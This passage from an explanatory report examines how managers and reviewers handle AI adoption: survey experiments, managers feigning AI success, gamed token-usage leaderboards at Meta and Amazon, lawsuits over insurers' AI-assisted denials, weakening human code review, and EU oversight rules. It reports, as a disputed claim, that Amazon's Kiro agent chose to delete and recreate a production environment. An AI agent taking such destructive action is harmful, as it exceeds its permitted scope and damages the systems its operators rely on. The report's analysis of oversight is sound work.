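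The effects look smaller in the raw answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, the control group rated its likelihood of speeding up AI use at about 3.3, and the job-loss group rated it about 0.4 lower. The average rating for halting new AI rose by 0.24, but only to about 1.6, which is closer to "not at all likely" than to the middle of the scale. The job-loss video made managers less eager for AI, but on average they still leaned slightly toward arguing for more of it.

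It also doesn't show managers protecting the size of their teams. A manager doing that would presumably turn against AI and hold on to her staff, but these managers scaled back their plans for both AI adoption and staffing, though on average they still planned to expand their teams. They also became no more willing to argue for hiring. Changes in how they rated AI's benefits and risks account for around 70% of the fall in adoption plans but very little of the fall in staffing plans. Merritt and colleagues speculate that a general sense of uncertainty made managers put off decisions of every kind. However, the fall in adoption plans was larger among managers who had intended to expand their teams, which is more consistent with self-protection because they had more to lose.

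The productivity video made little difference, probably because most of the managers already thought well of AI. Their willingness to argue for AI rose by 0.11, but the effect shrank by about half and was no longer distinguishable from chance in a smaller sample, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The video did raise willingness by around 0.2 among managers whose teams didn't use AI daily.

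These results may not generalize to middle managers as a whole. People who take surveys on Prolific are more comfortable with technology than most. Only about 30% of these managers described their role as mid-level, and more than half were supervisors or lower-level managers. They stated their intentions minutes after watching a video, when a cautious answer had no consequences for them. The job-loss video also went beyond giving information and ended by warning that adopting AI "could displace certain roles within your team". Some viewers may have felt that a less cautious answer would be callous. But the productivity video ended with a sales pitch for adopting AI, and managers mostly ignored it, so they weren't just repeating the last thing they had heard.

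Outside the experiment, fear of AI and use of AI go together. Makridis found that employees in the Gallup panel who thought technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years were 9 to 15 percentage points more likely to use AI often. This may be because people who use AI every day see what it can do, or because worried employees learn the tool to protect themselves. A manager, however, decides about other people's jobs, and she may keep her team from using a tool that she uses for her own e-mail.

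When a manager slows an AI system, the effect on oversight depends partly on how she does it. She rarely has to refuse the system outright. She can ask for another test, send the contract back to the legal department, or give the pilot to her least interested team. Oversight procedures give her respectable reasons for delay, because nobody gets into trouble for wanting another review. If the system is bad, the delay protects customers, and her motive hardly matters. If it is good, customers face the old error rate for longer, and executives come to see reviews as obstruction. They may then drop the review for the next system, which might need it.

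Blocking a system from the claims department also stops the firm from learning whether the manager was right, because nobody sees what mistakes the system would have made there.

### Clear plans and heavy use

Managers can also increase AI use. Makridis found that employees who said their organization had communicated a clear plan for AI were about 27 percentage points more likely to use it at least a few times a week. The comparison adjusts for age, education, several other traits and how employees rated their workplace in general. The gap is about as large as the share of all employees in the panel who used AI that often in early 2026, which was also about 27%.

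Gallup asked employees whether there was a clear plan and did not check with their employers, so its figures don't show that an executive can raise AI use by 27 points by announcing one. Someone who uses AI every day is more likely to have noticed the plan, read it and remembered it. Firms where AI is obviously useful may also be quicker to write one. Two people at the same firm can give opposite answers, depending on who their boss is. Of the management practices Makridis examined, recent meaningful feedback was most closely linked to reporting a clear plan. He suggests that employees infer the "strategy" more from how their managers behave than from formal policy. If so, staff learn about a rule on approved tools mainly from how their manager treats it.

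Makridis also looked at burnout and engagement. Gallup measures engagement with questions such as whether employees know what their job requires and whether their opinions count. Without a clear plan, frequent AI users reported 0.12 standard deviations more burnout than people who rarely or never used AI, and no more engagement. With a clear plan, they reported about 0.04 standard deviations more burnout and 0.20 more engagement.

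Those figures compare different people, who may differ in ambition or workplace quality. When Makridis instead compared each person with themselves at other times, the extra engagement associated with a clear plan fell from 0.21 to 0.06, and the association with burnout almost disappeared. So much of the original pattern probably came from who uses AI and where they work. Among people who changed employers, the burnout pattern was strong again. Frequent use without a clear plan was associated with 0.27 more burnout, and a clear plan offset most of that increase. But that sample was much smaller, and people choose their new employers. Makridis doesn't claim to have shown cause and effect.

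None of these outcomes measures oversight, because an employee can use AI daily, feel engaged and know the plan without ever checking what the system produces.

### When promotion outruns checking

If the head of claims has promised a 30% saving, every hour of review reduces it. She can weaken the check without abolishing it by granting exceptions for "simple" refusals and then widening what counts as simple. Her enthusiasm may also discourage her team leaders from bringing her awkward cases. It is unclear how common this is, because Merritt and colleagues measured how much AI the managers wanted, not how carefully they would check it.

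Shin and Sucher's interviews with 18 partners, managers and junior consultants at two major consulting firms show how managers can run short of time for checking even where nobody wants to skip it. Juniors said research that once took days now took 30 minutes. Managers had to catch the errors in the resulting work, coach the juniors and learn the tools themselves, with delivery targets that were unchanged or higher. On many teams, client work immediately filled the time that AI had saved.

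Suppose a manager has ten hours a week to read reports from five juniors. If each junior writes one report a week, she can spend two hours on each. If AI lets each junior write one every working day, she has 25 to read and can spend 24 minutes on each. The reports may also look better than before, which would make the errors harder to find.

Incentives made this worse, because both firms still rewarded billable hours and individual output and did little to recognize coaching or sharing what worked. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that managers will put their effort into what the firm measures, and Shin and Sucher expect the same. The firms had set no common standard for when AI output was good enough to send to a client, so managers had to decide for themselves, and two teams in the same building could be applying different controls without anyone intending it.

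In the teams that coped better, leaders temporarily lowered the targets for billable time, set aside hours for learning, and included the sharing of AI methods in performance reviews. Eighteen interviews can't establish that these changes caused the improvement, and consulting firms are unusual in billing by the hour. Still, the account is useful because it includes managers, their bosses and their juniors. It also suggests that a manager who asks for a slower rollout may be short of time rather than afraid of AI.

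### Feigned success

Some managers pretend that an AI system works rather than block it or make it work. *In Weak Job Market, Middle Managers Increasingly Forced to Feign AI Success* (Enriquez, 2026) draws on interviews with 50 middle managers over eight months from spring 2025. Enriquez, a sociologist, writes that they often go along with requests to automate work even where it does little good. They pretend that an AI tool wrote an error-free draft when the tool failed to produce a coherent one and they did the work themselves. She blames a weak job market, in which managers complain less and feel they have to sound optimistic about AI. Senior leaders can also track how actively each team uses the tools.

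In her article, an opinion piece, she doesn't say how many managers pretended to succeed or how she found them, so readers can't tell how common the practice is. A survey might not show this either, since managers who mislead their bosses to keep their jobs may not admit it to researchers.

At the two consulting firms, by contrast, Shin and Sucher found employees who avoided admitting that they had used AI, because their firms still equated personal effort with professional value. Like the manager who presents her own work as AI's, they were responding to what their bosses rewarded. A firm that rewards AI use in one department and personal effort in another could have both problems at once, and its records would then overstate AI use in the first department and understate it in the second.

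Pretending that an AI system works is especially damaging to oversight, because executives rely on reports of failure to decide whether to fix, restrict or stop it. Suppose the insurer's system drafts 2,000 refusals a week and 200 of them are wrong. Reviewers quietly rewrite 150 of those, and the other 50 reach customers. If the head of claims reports the rewrites, executives see a 10% error rate. If she lets the rewritten letters count as the system's own work, they see at most the 50 errors that reached customers, a rate of 2.5%. That makes the reviewers look like an unnecessary expense, but removing them would raise the number of wrong refusals reaching customers from 50 a week to 200.

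The head of claims hid the evidence that her own reviewers were necessary, though she may have meant no harm. She was keeping up the department's reputation, and customers were getting better letters than the AI system would have sent them.

### Why executives are more optimistic than managers

If managers hide failures from their bosses, executives should think better of AI than managers do, and surveys show that they do. *Accountable Acceleration* (Korst, Puntoni and Tambe, 2025) reports a survey of about 800 decision-makers at US companies with more than 1,000 employees. Among vice presidents and above, 81% believed that their company's returns on generative AI were positive, compared with 69% of mid-level managers. The gap was wider for strongly positive returns, which 45% of senior executives but only 27% of middle managers reported. Those figures are from *Managers and Executives Disagree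 on AI—and It's Costing Companies* (Korst, Puntoni and Tambe, 2026), as summarized in Eberly's *Middle Management As The Front Line Of AI Transformation*.

The two groups also disagree about speed. In the 2025 survey, 56% of vice presidents and above thought their organization was adopting AI much more quickly than others, compared with 28% of mid-level managers. The managers' answers are more believable, at least on this question, because more than half of a broad group of large companies are unlikely to be much quicker than the rest.

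The gap has other explanations besides feigned success. Senior leaders use AI more than anyone else in the Gallup panel, and it may work well for their tasks, such as summarizing documents. They are also responsible for the decision to buy it, which gives them a reason to see good results. Managers see AI's mistakes firsthand and have to fix them, but they may miss benefits that appear only in company-wide accounts. The executives and managers in these surveys also may not work for the same firms. Since 69% of the managers saw positive returns, the disagreement is mostly about how well AI works, not whether it works.

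A better test would compare what managers tell their own bosses with what they tell an outsider who promises confidentiality. If managers were equally cautious with both, the executives alone would be to blame for not listening. If managers were much more optimistic with their bosses, executives would know that the firm's failure reports were unreliable.

Executives can also rely less on the manager's account. At the consulting firms, leaders who joined working sessions got a clearer view of the trade-offs their managers faced, according to Shin and Sucher. Enriquez favors systems that let employees override the software without a penalty, which makes it easier to admit that it failed. The insurer could also have its review screen automatically record every draft that a reviewer rewrites. The head of claims would then no longer have to choose between reporting the system's errors and looking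 successful. But executives would have to avoid holding the rewrites against her. If they rated her a poor adopter of AI because the number was high, she could tell her staff to write the difficult letters somewhere else and paste them in.

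## Targets for AI use and how staff game them

Some firms rate managers and staff by how much they use AI. Executives who approved a large AI budget have to show that the spending pays off, and good evidence is hard to get. To get it, the chief operating officer at the invented insurer would have to find out whether customers now get better decisions. Counting how many employees opened the AI tool this week is much easier. The count goes onto a dashboard, managers bring it up in meetings and sometimes in performance reviews, and staff find ways to raise it. Once the employer sets a level that staff should reach, the count becomes a usage target.

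Software companies often count tokens, the small chunks of text that an AI model reads and writes. OpenAI estimates that a token is about four characters and that a prompt of one or two sentences takes about 30 tokens (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*). AI agents can use far more because they run for hours, carrying out a series of steps without anyone typing.

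### Tokenmaxxing

In early 2026, people in Silicon Valley began to say "tokenmaxxing" for using as many AI tokens as possible. The best-known case was at Meta, where an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's model Claude. It covered more than 85,000 employees and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". Employees on it used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user used 281 billion, which Munis estimates would cost more than $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens. Nine billion short prompts would contain about that many tokens, so agents must have used nearly all of them.

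The employee took the board down in April, two days after the news site The Information reported on it. Meta said it had not asked for this. The company reportedly kept a separate official dashboard for software engineers.

Engineers at several companies told Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter about the software industry, how they inflate their AI use. One at Microsoft asked AI about things he could have looked up faster in the documentation, and had it build prototypes that he threw away. He was fairly new and didn't want to look like someone who "uses too little AI", Orosz reported in *The Pulse*. At Salesforce, a widget showed engineers a minimum expected spend, recently $170 a month across two coding tools. They could also see what any colleague spent, and many aimed slightly above the average. If everyone spent 5% more than the previous month's average, the average would rise by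 about 80% in a year, even if nobody did more useful work.

Employees have reason to pad their token counts if they think the counts affect their careers. Meta had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026. *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) reports an engineering manager there saying that token use was one of the things managers looked at when comparing engineers' performance. A low count was not a bad sign by itself, but an engineer with a low count and little to show for the year looked like a clear low performer. Engineers whose results are already in doubt therefore have the most to gain from padding.

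The Chinese news site Huxiu reported in *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026) that 26 employees had sued Meta over its layoffs of nearly 8,000 people in May. The employees allege that the company considered token use and AI activity when choosing whom to dismiss, and that it included time on sick or parental leave in the count, which would have penalized people for being ill.

Amazon told its staff that usage statistics would not affect performance reviews. Several employees nevertheless believed that managers were watching the data, according to Tom's Hardware, and one complained of "so much pressure to use these tools". An employee can't see what her manager looks at before writing a review, and leaving an agent running takes her almost no effort, so padding her usage is a sensible precaution even if she thinks the assurance is probably true. Some managers also undermined the assurance. One employee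 admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated after management told them they weren't using AI enough.

Amazon's leaderboard, KiroRank, scored employees on their activity in Kiro, the company's own AI coding tool. Some employees used MeshClaw, an internal system for running agents, to raise their token counts with pointless tasks. MeshClaw agents can sort e-mail and start code deployments, so these tasks may have risked more than the money wasted on tokens. They also leave records of meaningless activity that anyone monitoring the agents has to filter out.

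Amazon closed its KiroRank leaderboard on May 29, 2026, according to the Miami Herald. The company announced that the leaderboard was closing because it had succeeded in encouraging people to use AI. But senior vice president Dave Treadwell reportedly told staff that the leaderboard had created extra costs, and asked them not to "use AI just for the sake of using AI".

### What firms counted next

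After closing its internal AI leaderboard, Amazon began to track "normalized deployments", which The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* describes as AI-generated code that is useful. *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026) reports that Salesforce introduced "Agentic Work Units", meant to count completed work. These are harder to inflate than token counts, but staff could still split one piece of work into several. Conaway, who works at DORA, a research group that studies software teams, prefers measures that good teams already used, such as how quickly they resolve incidents and how much code they have to redo.

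Uber spent its whole AI budget for 2026 in four months and then capped employees' token spending at $1,500 a month, according to *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards* (Rogelberg, 2026). A cap limits waste but doesn't show which uses are worth paying for.

Shopify kept its AI usage figures visible but changed how it responded to them. It renamed its leaderboard a "usage dashboard" and automatically cut off anyone whose spending suddenly spiked until they confirmed it was intentional. Its head of engineering also asked the biggest spenders what they were doing. Orosz thinks these questions would have exposed and embarrassed anyone who was padding their usage. The account comes mostly from the head of engineering, so it is weak evidence that the approach worked. But the method is sound, because a person looks at the work before anyone treats a high figure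 as an achievement.

Amazon's October 2026 guidelines for engineers go further than its spring policy. An engineer who finds that AI doesn't help should document why and tell her manager, which the company calls "a finding, not a failing". This gives staff a respectable way to report that a tool doesn't work, an option that middle managers who feign success don't have. But the guidelines also endorse using counts of AI use "with care and judgement" in thinking about employees' careers, as Osmonbekov reported in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (2026). They also encourage managers to compare the lightest and heaviest AI users on their teams. Employees who distrusted the earlier assurance therefore have little reason to stop padding their AI use.

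### The outages at Amazon

Wasted tokens cost money, but a target could do more harm if it led people to skip checks. Critics cite Amazon's case most often, though the company disputes much of it.

In November 2025, Treadwell and another senior vice president, Peter DeSantis, signed a memo that made Kiro the recommended AI coding tool, according to The Star's *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). Leaders reportedly set a target for 80% of developers to use AI every week and tracked adoption closely. They also had a commercial interest, because Amazon sells Kiro to customers.

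In mid-December, a tool that customers use to track their cloud costs went down for 13 hours. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper counted at least two incidents linked to AI coding assistants at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business.

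Amazon replied that user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, was the cause and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The interruption affected one service in one of Amazon's 39 regions. The company called the report of a second event "entirely false" and said it had added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access (access to the systems that customers use).

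Both accounts of the December outage can be true, because an engineer can mistakenly give an agent too much access and the agent can then delete something. Even if the outage was user error, people may make that mistake more often when their employer is urging them to use agents.

The second dispute concerns Amazon's shopping site, which had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026. Amazon reportedly lost 6.3 million orders in the one on March 5. According to the Financial Times, a briefing note for a meeting about the outages described a "trend of incidents" over several months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026), somebody removed that reference before the meeting. CNBC, which also obtained internal documents, reported that Treadwell had acknowledged safeguards for generative AI were not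 fully established. He planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the store.

The note also required senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, according to the Financial Times. Amazon denied this to Fortune (Rogelberg, *‘Proceed with caution’*, 2026).

In its public statement, Amazon said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon described the cause as "unrelated to AI", even though the inaccurate advice came from an AI tool. It also pointed out that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

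The disagreement is partly about dates. Amazon's statement covers outages within about a week, while the reported note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. So AI-assisted changes could have contributed to earlier incidents even if the March incidents involved no AI-written code.

The sign-off rule is harder to reconcile. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes temporary rules requiring engineers to document changes to about 335 critical retail systems and get additional approvals. A rule for all critical changes would cover AI-assisted ones without singling them out. The note may have described a proposal that Amazon dropped or broadened, but no published document shows whether it did.

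The evidence suggests that Amazon promoted AI coding faster than it built controls for it. Treadwell reportedly acknowledged the missing safeguards, and the company made peer review mandatory for production access only after the December outage. But there is no public evidence that any engineer skipped a check to meet a target. A developer can meet a weekly-use target with a single prompt, so the target gives little reason to rush. The token leaderboards put more pressure on people, but they can't explain the December outage, because Amazon introduced them in 2026, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon*.

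Other causes are also possible. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October and another 16,000 in January, which may have left fewer people who knew the systems. AI also lets engineers produce more code for colleagues to review, whether or not the company sets a target for its use. Neither the news reports nor Amazon's statements include the data needed to separate these causes: the failure rates of AI-assisted and other changes, which teams skipped reviews, and how hard their managers pushed them to use AI.

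### Do targets get people to do useful work?

The main argument for targets is that most people won't try something new without an incentive. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, made this point even though he disliked Amazon's token race, as Roytburg reported in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (2026). People who don't expect a tool to help won't spend time learning it, so they never find out whether it would. DORA's research found that about 30% of developers had little or no trust in AI output. Usage counts can also help a firm find people with good methods that others could copy.

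Companies often defend targets by pointing out that heavy users produce more. At Uber, engineers who used AI agents on at least 20 days a month submitted 52% more proposed code changes than the others. But productive engineers may use every tool more, and the figure doesn't show whether the extra changes were any good.

The best evidence comes from a medical-device company in China. For *When Less Is More* (2026), Gong, Hou and colleagues obtained the text and time of every query that about 5,000 office, sales and technical staff sent to the company's internal AI assistant. The company opened the assistant to them in March 2025, and by the end of the month only 14.8% had tried it. The company then required everyone to send 200 queries a month. It warned staff the first time they missed the target and fined them 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, for repeated failures.

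By the end of June, 59.1% had used the assistant at least once. The company imposed the rule everywhere at the same time, so there is no comparison group, but the target probably did get people to try the tool, since the share had tripled within a month.

Much of the use was padding. In a typical month, 12% of active users sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. Activity more than doubled in the last working days of the month. Exact repeats of an employee's own earlier queries and queries unrelated to work made up 31% of the total. An executive who saw only the total would have overestimated real use by almost half. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts such padding, since the company paid for the number of queries and not for their value.

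In July, after branches complained about the burden, headquarters halved the target to 100. It did this without looking at what people were asking, although it had every query on file. Some branches applied the change immediately and others months later or never, so Gong and colleagues could compare employees under the two targets in the same month:

| Monthly queries per employee | Change under the lower target |
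|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 |
| Repeated or off-task | −26.0 |
| Work-related and not repeated | −2.7 |

The last figure is indistinguishable from zero, but the data would also fit a loss of up to about 12 useful queries a month. People made more of the queries most closely related to their jobs. First-time use also rose briefly after the change, so the lower target doesn't seem to have put off beginners.

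Monthly sales rose by 7% among the roughly 500 salespeople whose results the researchers could see. This is encouraging, but the salespeople worked in only eight branches, and the effect seems large for such a small change. Even at two minutes each, 29 fewer queries would free only about an hour a month. Gong and colleagues suggest that people may also have used the assistant for better purposes, or stopped rushing through queries at the end of the month when they should have been selling. They can't tell from their data how much each of these contributed.

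The study suggests that a firm can lower its target and still give staff a modest push to try AI, and that the use it loses will be mostly padding. It doesn't show that 100 is the right number, or that having a target is better than having none. A temporary target would fit the argument about habits better than a permanent one, because an employee who has learned the tool no longer needs the push.

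But lowering a target can be harder than setting one. Headquarters had announced the original rule in a formal notice but sent the reduction as a memo, which some branches read as a guideline. Their personnel teams waited for written confirmation, and at the end of the year 15 of the 42 branches in the study were still enforcing the original 200 queries a month.

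## The employee who must check the AI

Usage targets increase the amount of AI output that a firm has to check. Firms usually give this job to a human reviewer, an employee who looks at the output before it takes effect. At the invented insurer, the reviewer reads draft refusals and either approves them or explains in writing why she disagrees.

The employee needs enough time to read the customer's file, the skill to spot an error in it, and evidence other than the AI's draft. She also needs the authority to overrule the system and good reason to believe she won't lose a bonus or her job for doing so. Any one of these can be missing even when she has the rest. A doctor with an hour per claim will miss an error if the screen shows only the AI's summary. A reviewer who finds the error can't do much if the software only lets her refer it to a manager who never replies.

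*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar list from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. An overseer is effective only if she has the power to intervene, knows enough to recognize a problem, is in control of herself (not exhausted, for example) and intends to do the job properly. Training and software can help with knowledge, but her intentions depend partly on what her employer rewards. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds organizational conditions such as time, resources and clear responsibilities. It also warns about arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

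### How much time a file gets

Time is the easiest of these conditions to calculate. A reviewer who has to get through 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, if she takes no breaks. If the AI system produces twice as many cases and the firm adds no review hours, she has 36 seconds for each.

If a careful check takes 15 minutes, she can do 32 a day, which is 8% of the cases. The firm could have her check only those and let the rest through. This may stop fewer errors than skimming every case, even though it sounds more honest. If she catches nine in ten errors in the cases she checks carefully, she stops about 7% of all errors, while a skim of every case that caught one in ten would stop 10%. But a careful sample shows the firm how often the system is wrong, and it can stop more than 7% of errors if the firm can tell which cases are risky and has her check those.

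Faas and colleagues gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, a little under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches that used their judgment, such as concentrating on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer where the AI was weak. Nobody's pay depended on the result, so the frustration came from the work itself.

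### Why approving is easier than overruling

A reviewer who overrules the system visibly slows her own work, and her written reasons give her boss something to dispute. If she approves one of the system's mistaken refusals, her figures look good and the mistake may never be found.

Suppose a reviewer needs one minute to approve a draft and 12 minutes to overrule it. If she approves a wrong refusal, there is a 2% chance that the customer appeals and somebody traces the mistake to her, which she would dislike as much as five hours of extra work. On average, that risk is as bad for her as six minutes of extra work (2% of 300 minutes). Overruling the refusal would take her 11 minutes longer than approving it, so a purely selfish reviewer would approve it even if she were certain that it was wrong.

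Suppose the firm rechecks enough files to raise the chance of discovery to 10%. The expected loss from approving a wrong refusal rises to 30 minutes, and she does better to overrule any draft she thinks is more than about 37% likely to be wrong. Real reviewers also care about customers, and many would overrule the first draft even though they would lose by it. But a firm that relies on this leaves its most conscientious employees with the worst figures.

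Firms can also reduce the difference in effort between approving and disagreeing. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that people making high-stakes decisions with AI justify them in their own words. If the insurer asks for reasons only when a reviewer disagrees, it discourages disagreement. If it also asked for a sentence from the customer's file with each approval, reviewers would have much less incentive to click through, but this would take time that the department head may not have paid for.

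### Cigna and UnitedHealth in court

The lawsuit over Cigna's PxDx software is partly about what a reviewer has to look at. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where each side summarized its case, the patients allege that doctors approved denials in batches without evaluating each claim. Cigna calls the alleged average of 1.2 seconds per claim inaccurate. It describes PxDx as a way to approve covered services faster and to pick out claims whose diagnosis codes don't match its coverage policies. Cigna says a medical director then reviewed the procedure, the code, the policy and other basic information, and could approve the denial.

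A quick check of whether a code appears on a list may be accurate, and a doctor adds little to it by reading the patient's history, but no one could decide in a second or two whether a particular patient needed a particular test. So the legal dispute is about which of these tasks Cigna owed its members, and the speed of the reviews can't settle it alone. Cigna also argues that its doctors would overturn a denial on appeal if they received evidence of medical necessity. That helps patients who appeal, but they have to find the error themselves.

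The court dismissed the patients' main claim for benefits but let some of them pursue claims that Cigna breached its duty to act in members' interests and violated California's unfair-competition law. By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines*. The parties asked the judge to set an October 29 deadline for the plaintiffs' request to proceed as a class action. The existing schedule put the trial in November 2027.

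The UnitedHealth case raises the question of whether employees were free to disagree with the AI. Case managers at naviHealth reportedly had to keep patients' nursing-home stays within 1% of the length projected by an algorithm called nH Predict. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, a case manager couldn't give anyone an extra day without missing it. If it applied to the average of 50 such patients, she would have ten extra days to share among them, and could give more only by sending other patients home early.

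UnitedHealth's health-services arm, Optum, says the tool is a guide that helps inform families and caregivers about the care a patient may need. An Optum spokesperson told Becker's that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the member's plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit (*Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). In March 2026, a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents, including internal records on whether the technology was designed to override doctors' clinical judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*.

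Becker's reported in *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* that in February 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed several claims but let the patients argue that UnitedHealth broke its contract with them and its duty of good faith. The patients argue in the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that they paid premiums for a claims-review process and got nH Predict instead. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the court gave them until December 31, 2026 to ask for class certification and said it expects the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. The allegations against both insurers remain unproven.

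### When people stop checking

People also stop checking when nobody is pressing them to approve. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without much thought. They checked less when they were in a hurry, when they thought the task didn't matter, and after the AI had been right several times. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one said. Some chose to check less to save effort, while others noticed they were doing so only when something went wrong. One user began checking again after an AI system cited an article that did not exist.

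The interviewees also described staying busy without evaluating the AI's work. They approved commands, asked the AI to fix things and had long exchanges with it, but checked only whether the end result seemed to work, so an employer who counted their clicks would have wrongly thought they were attentive.

The researchers also ran an experiment, because twelve people's recollections of their own lapses can't show how often errors get through. Thirty-six people who knew the programming language Python each completed six short tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code, in two it made an error that automatic checks exposed, and in two it made an error that passed those checks. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

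Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden errors for which the researchers had usable results. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they handed in the work with a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases they went beyond the required automatic check, but often what they did couldn't have revealed the error. In one task the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not have exposed this, but entering a charge and a refund of the same amount would have, because the balance should have been zero.

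Beginner programmers fixed about 17% of the hidden errors, intermediate ones 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A firm that picks its most enthusiastic AI users as reviewers may therefore be choosing on the wrong basis.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This fits the idea that good checks take time but doesn't prove it, because some of the extra time probably went into repairing the error, and the researchers did not randomly assign time limits.

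The effect of a visible failure seemed to wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came directly after a task with an obvious error, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is a hint at most. But if attention fades after one correct result, a claims reviewer who sees nine good drafts for every bad one would find it hard to catch the bad ones.

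### A software company that doubled its output

At a real company, more output and less human review did not cause obvious damage. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year, as measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can review before the author merges it into the shared version. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

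Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Because more developers were also contributing, the total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. The load on each reviewer therefore doubled, as in the arithmetic above. The firm responded mainly by having AI do more of the review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
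|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

Human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment, before and after. The typical reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. One would expect this if approving is the easiest way to deal with extra work.

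The share of pull requests that were reverts, in which developers undo a change after merging it, fell slightly as human review declined. If review had been catching many serious errors, that share should have risen. Reverts per developer did rise, to about 1.4 times their earlier level, but pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times theirs, estimated the same way. A developer who used to have two reverts in every 100 pull requests would now have 2.8 in 180, or about 1.6%.

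This is evidence against the simple account that review fails and quality collapses. Some of the human reviews that disappeared may have caught little, and the automated reviewers may have caught errors that people no longer looked for. Reviewers also continued to scrutinize AI-written code. After the goal was set, pull requests that the firm labeled as AI-written got about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

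But reverts are a crude measure, because somebody has to notice a problem and decide to undo the change rather than repair it. Pull requests that fixed bugs grew to 2.6 times their earlier level, faster than the total. The researchers could not tell whether the bugs were old or came from new AI-written code. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is mildly reassuring. He and his colleagues conclude there was no sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

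The firm had set a target for merged pull requests but none for depth of review, and reviews became shallower. He and his colleagues recommend setting targets for both and deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review. Requiring senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes, as Amazon reportedly planned to do, would add to the workload of a small group unless they gave up other work.

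*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code projects at 224 organizations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI authorship, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very prolific contributors may account for it.

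Reviewers are also using AI. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed had used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review, and between 13% and 23%, depending on the use, had let AI write review comments on its own. Interviews suggest that the growing volume of work pushed them toward this. AI may well improve reviews, but people can no longer tell from a record naming a human reviewer how much of the review that person did.

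### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, describes a reviewer's needs more fully than most rules do. Its oversight requirements cover "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit decisions. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it.

Article 14 is mostly about design. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable them to:

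- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

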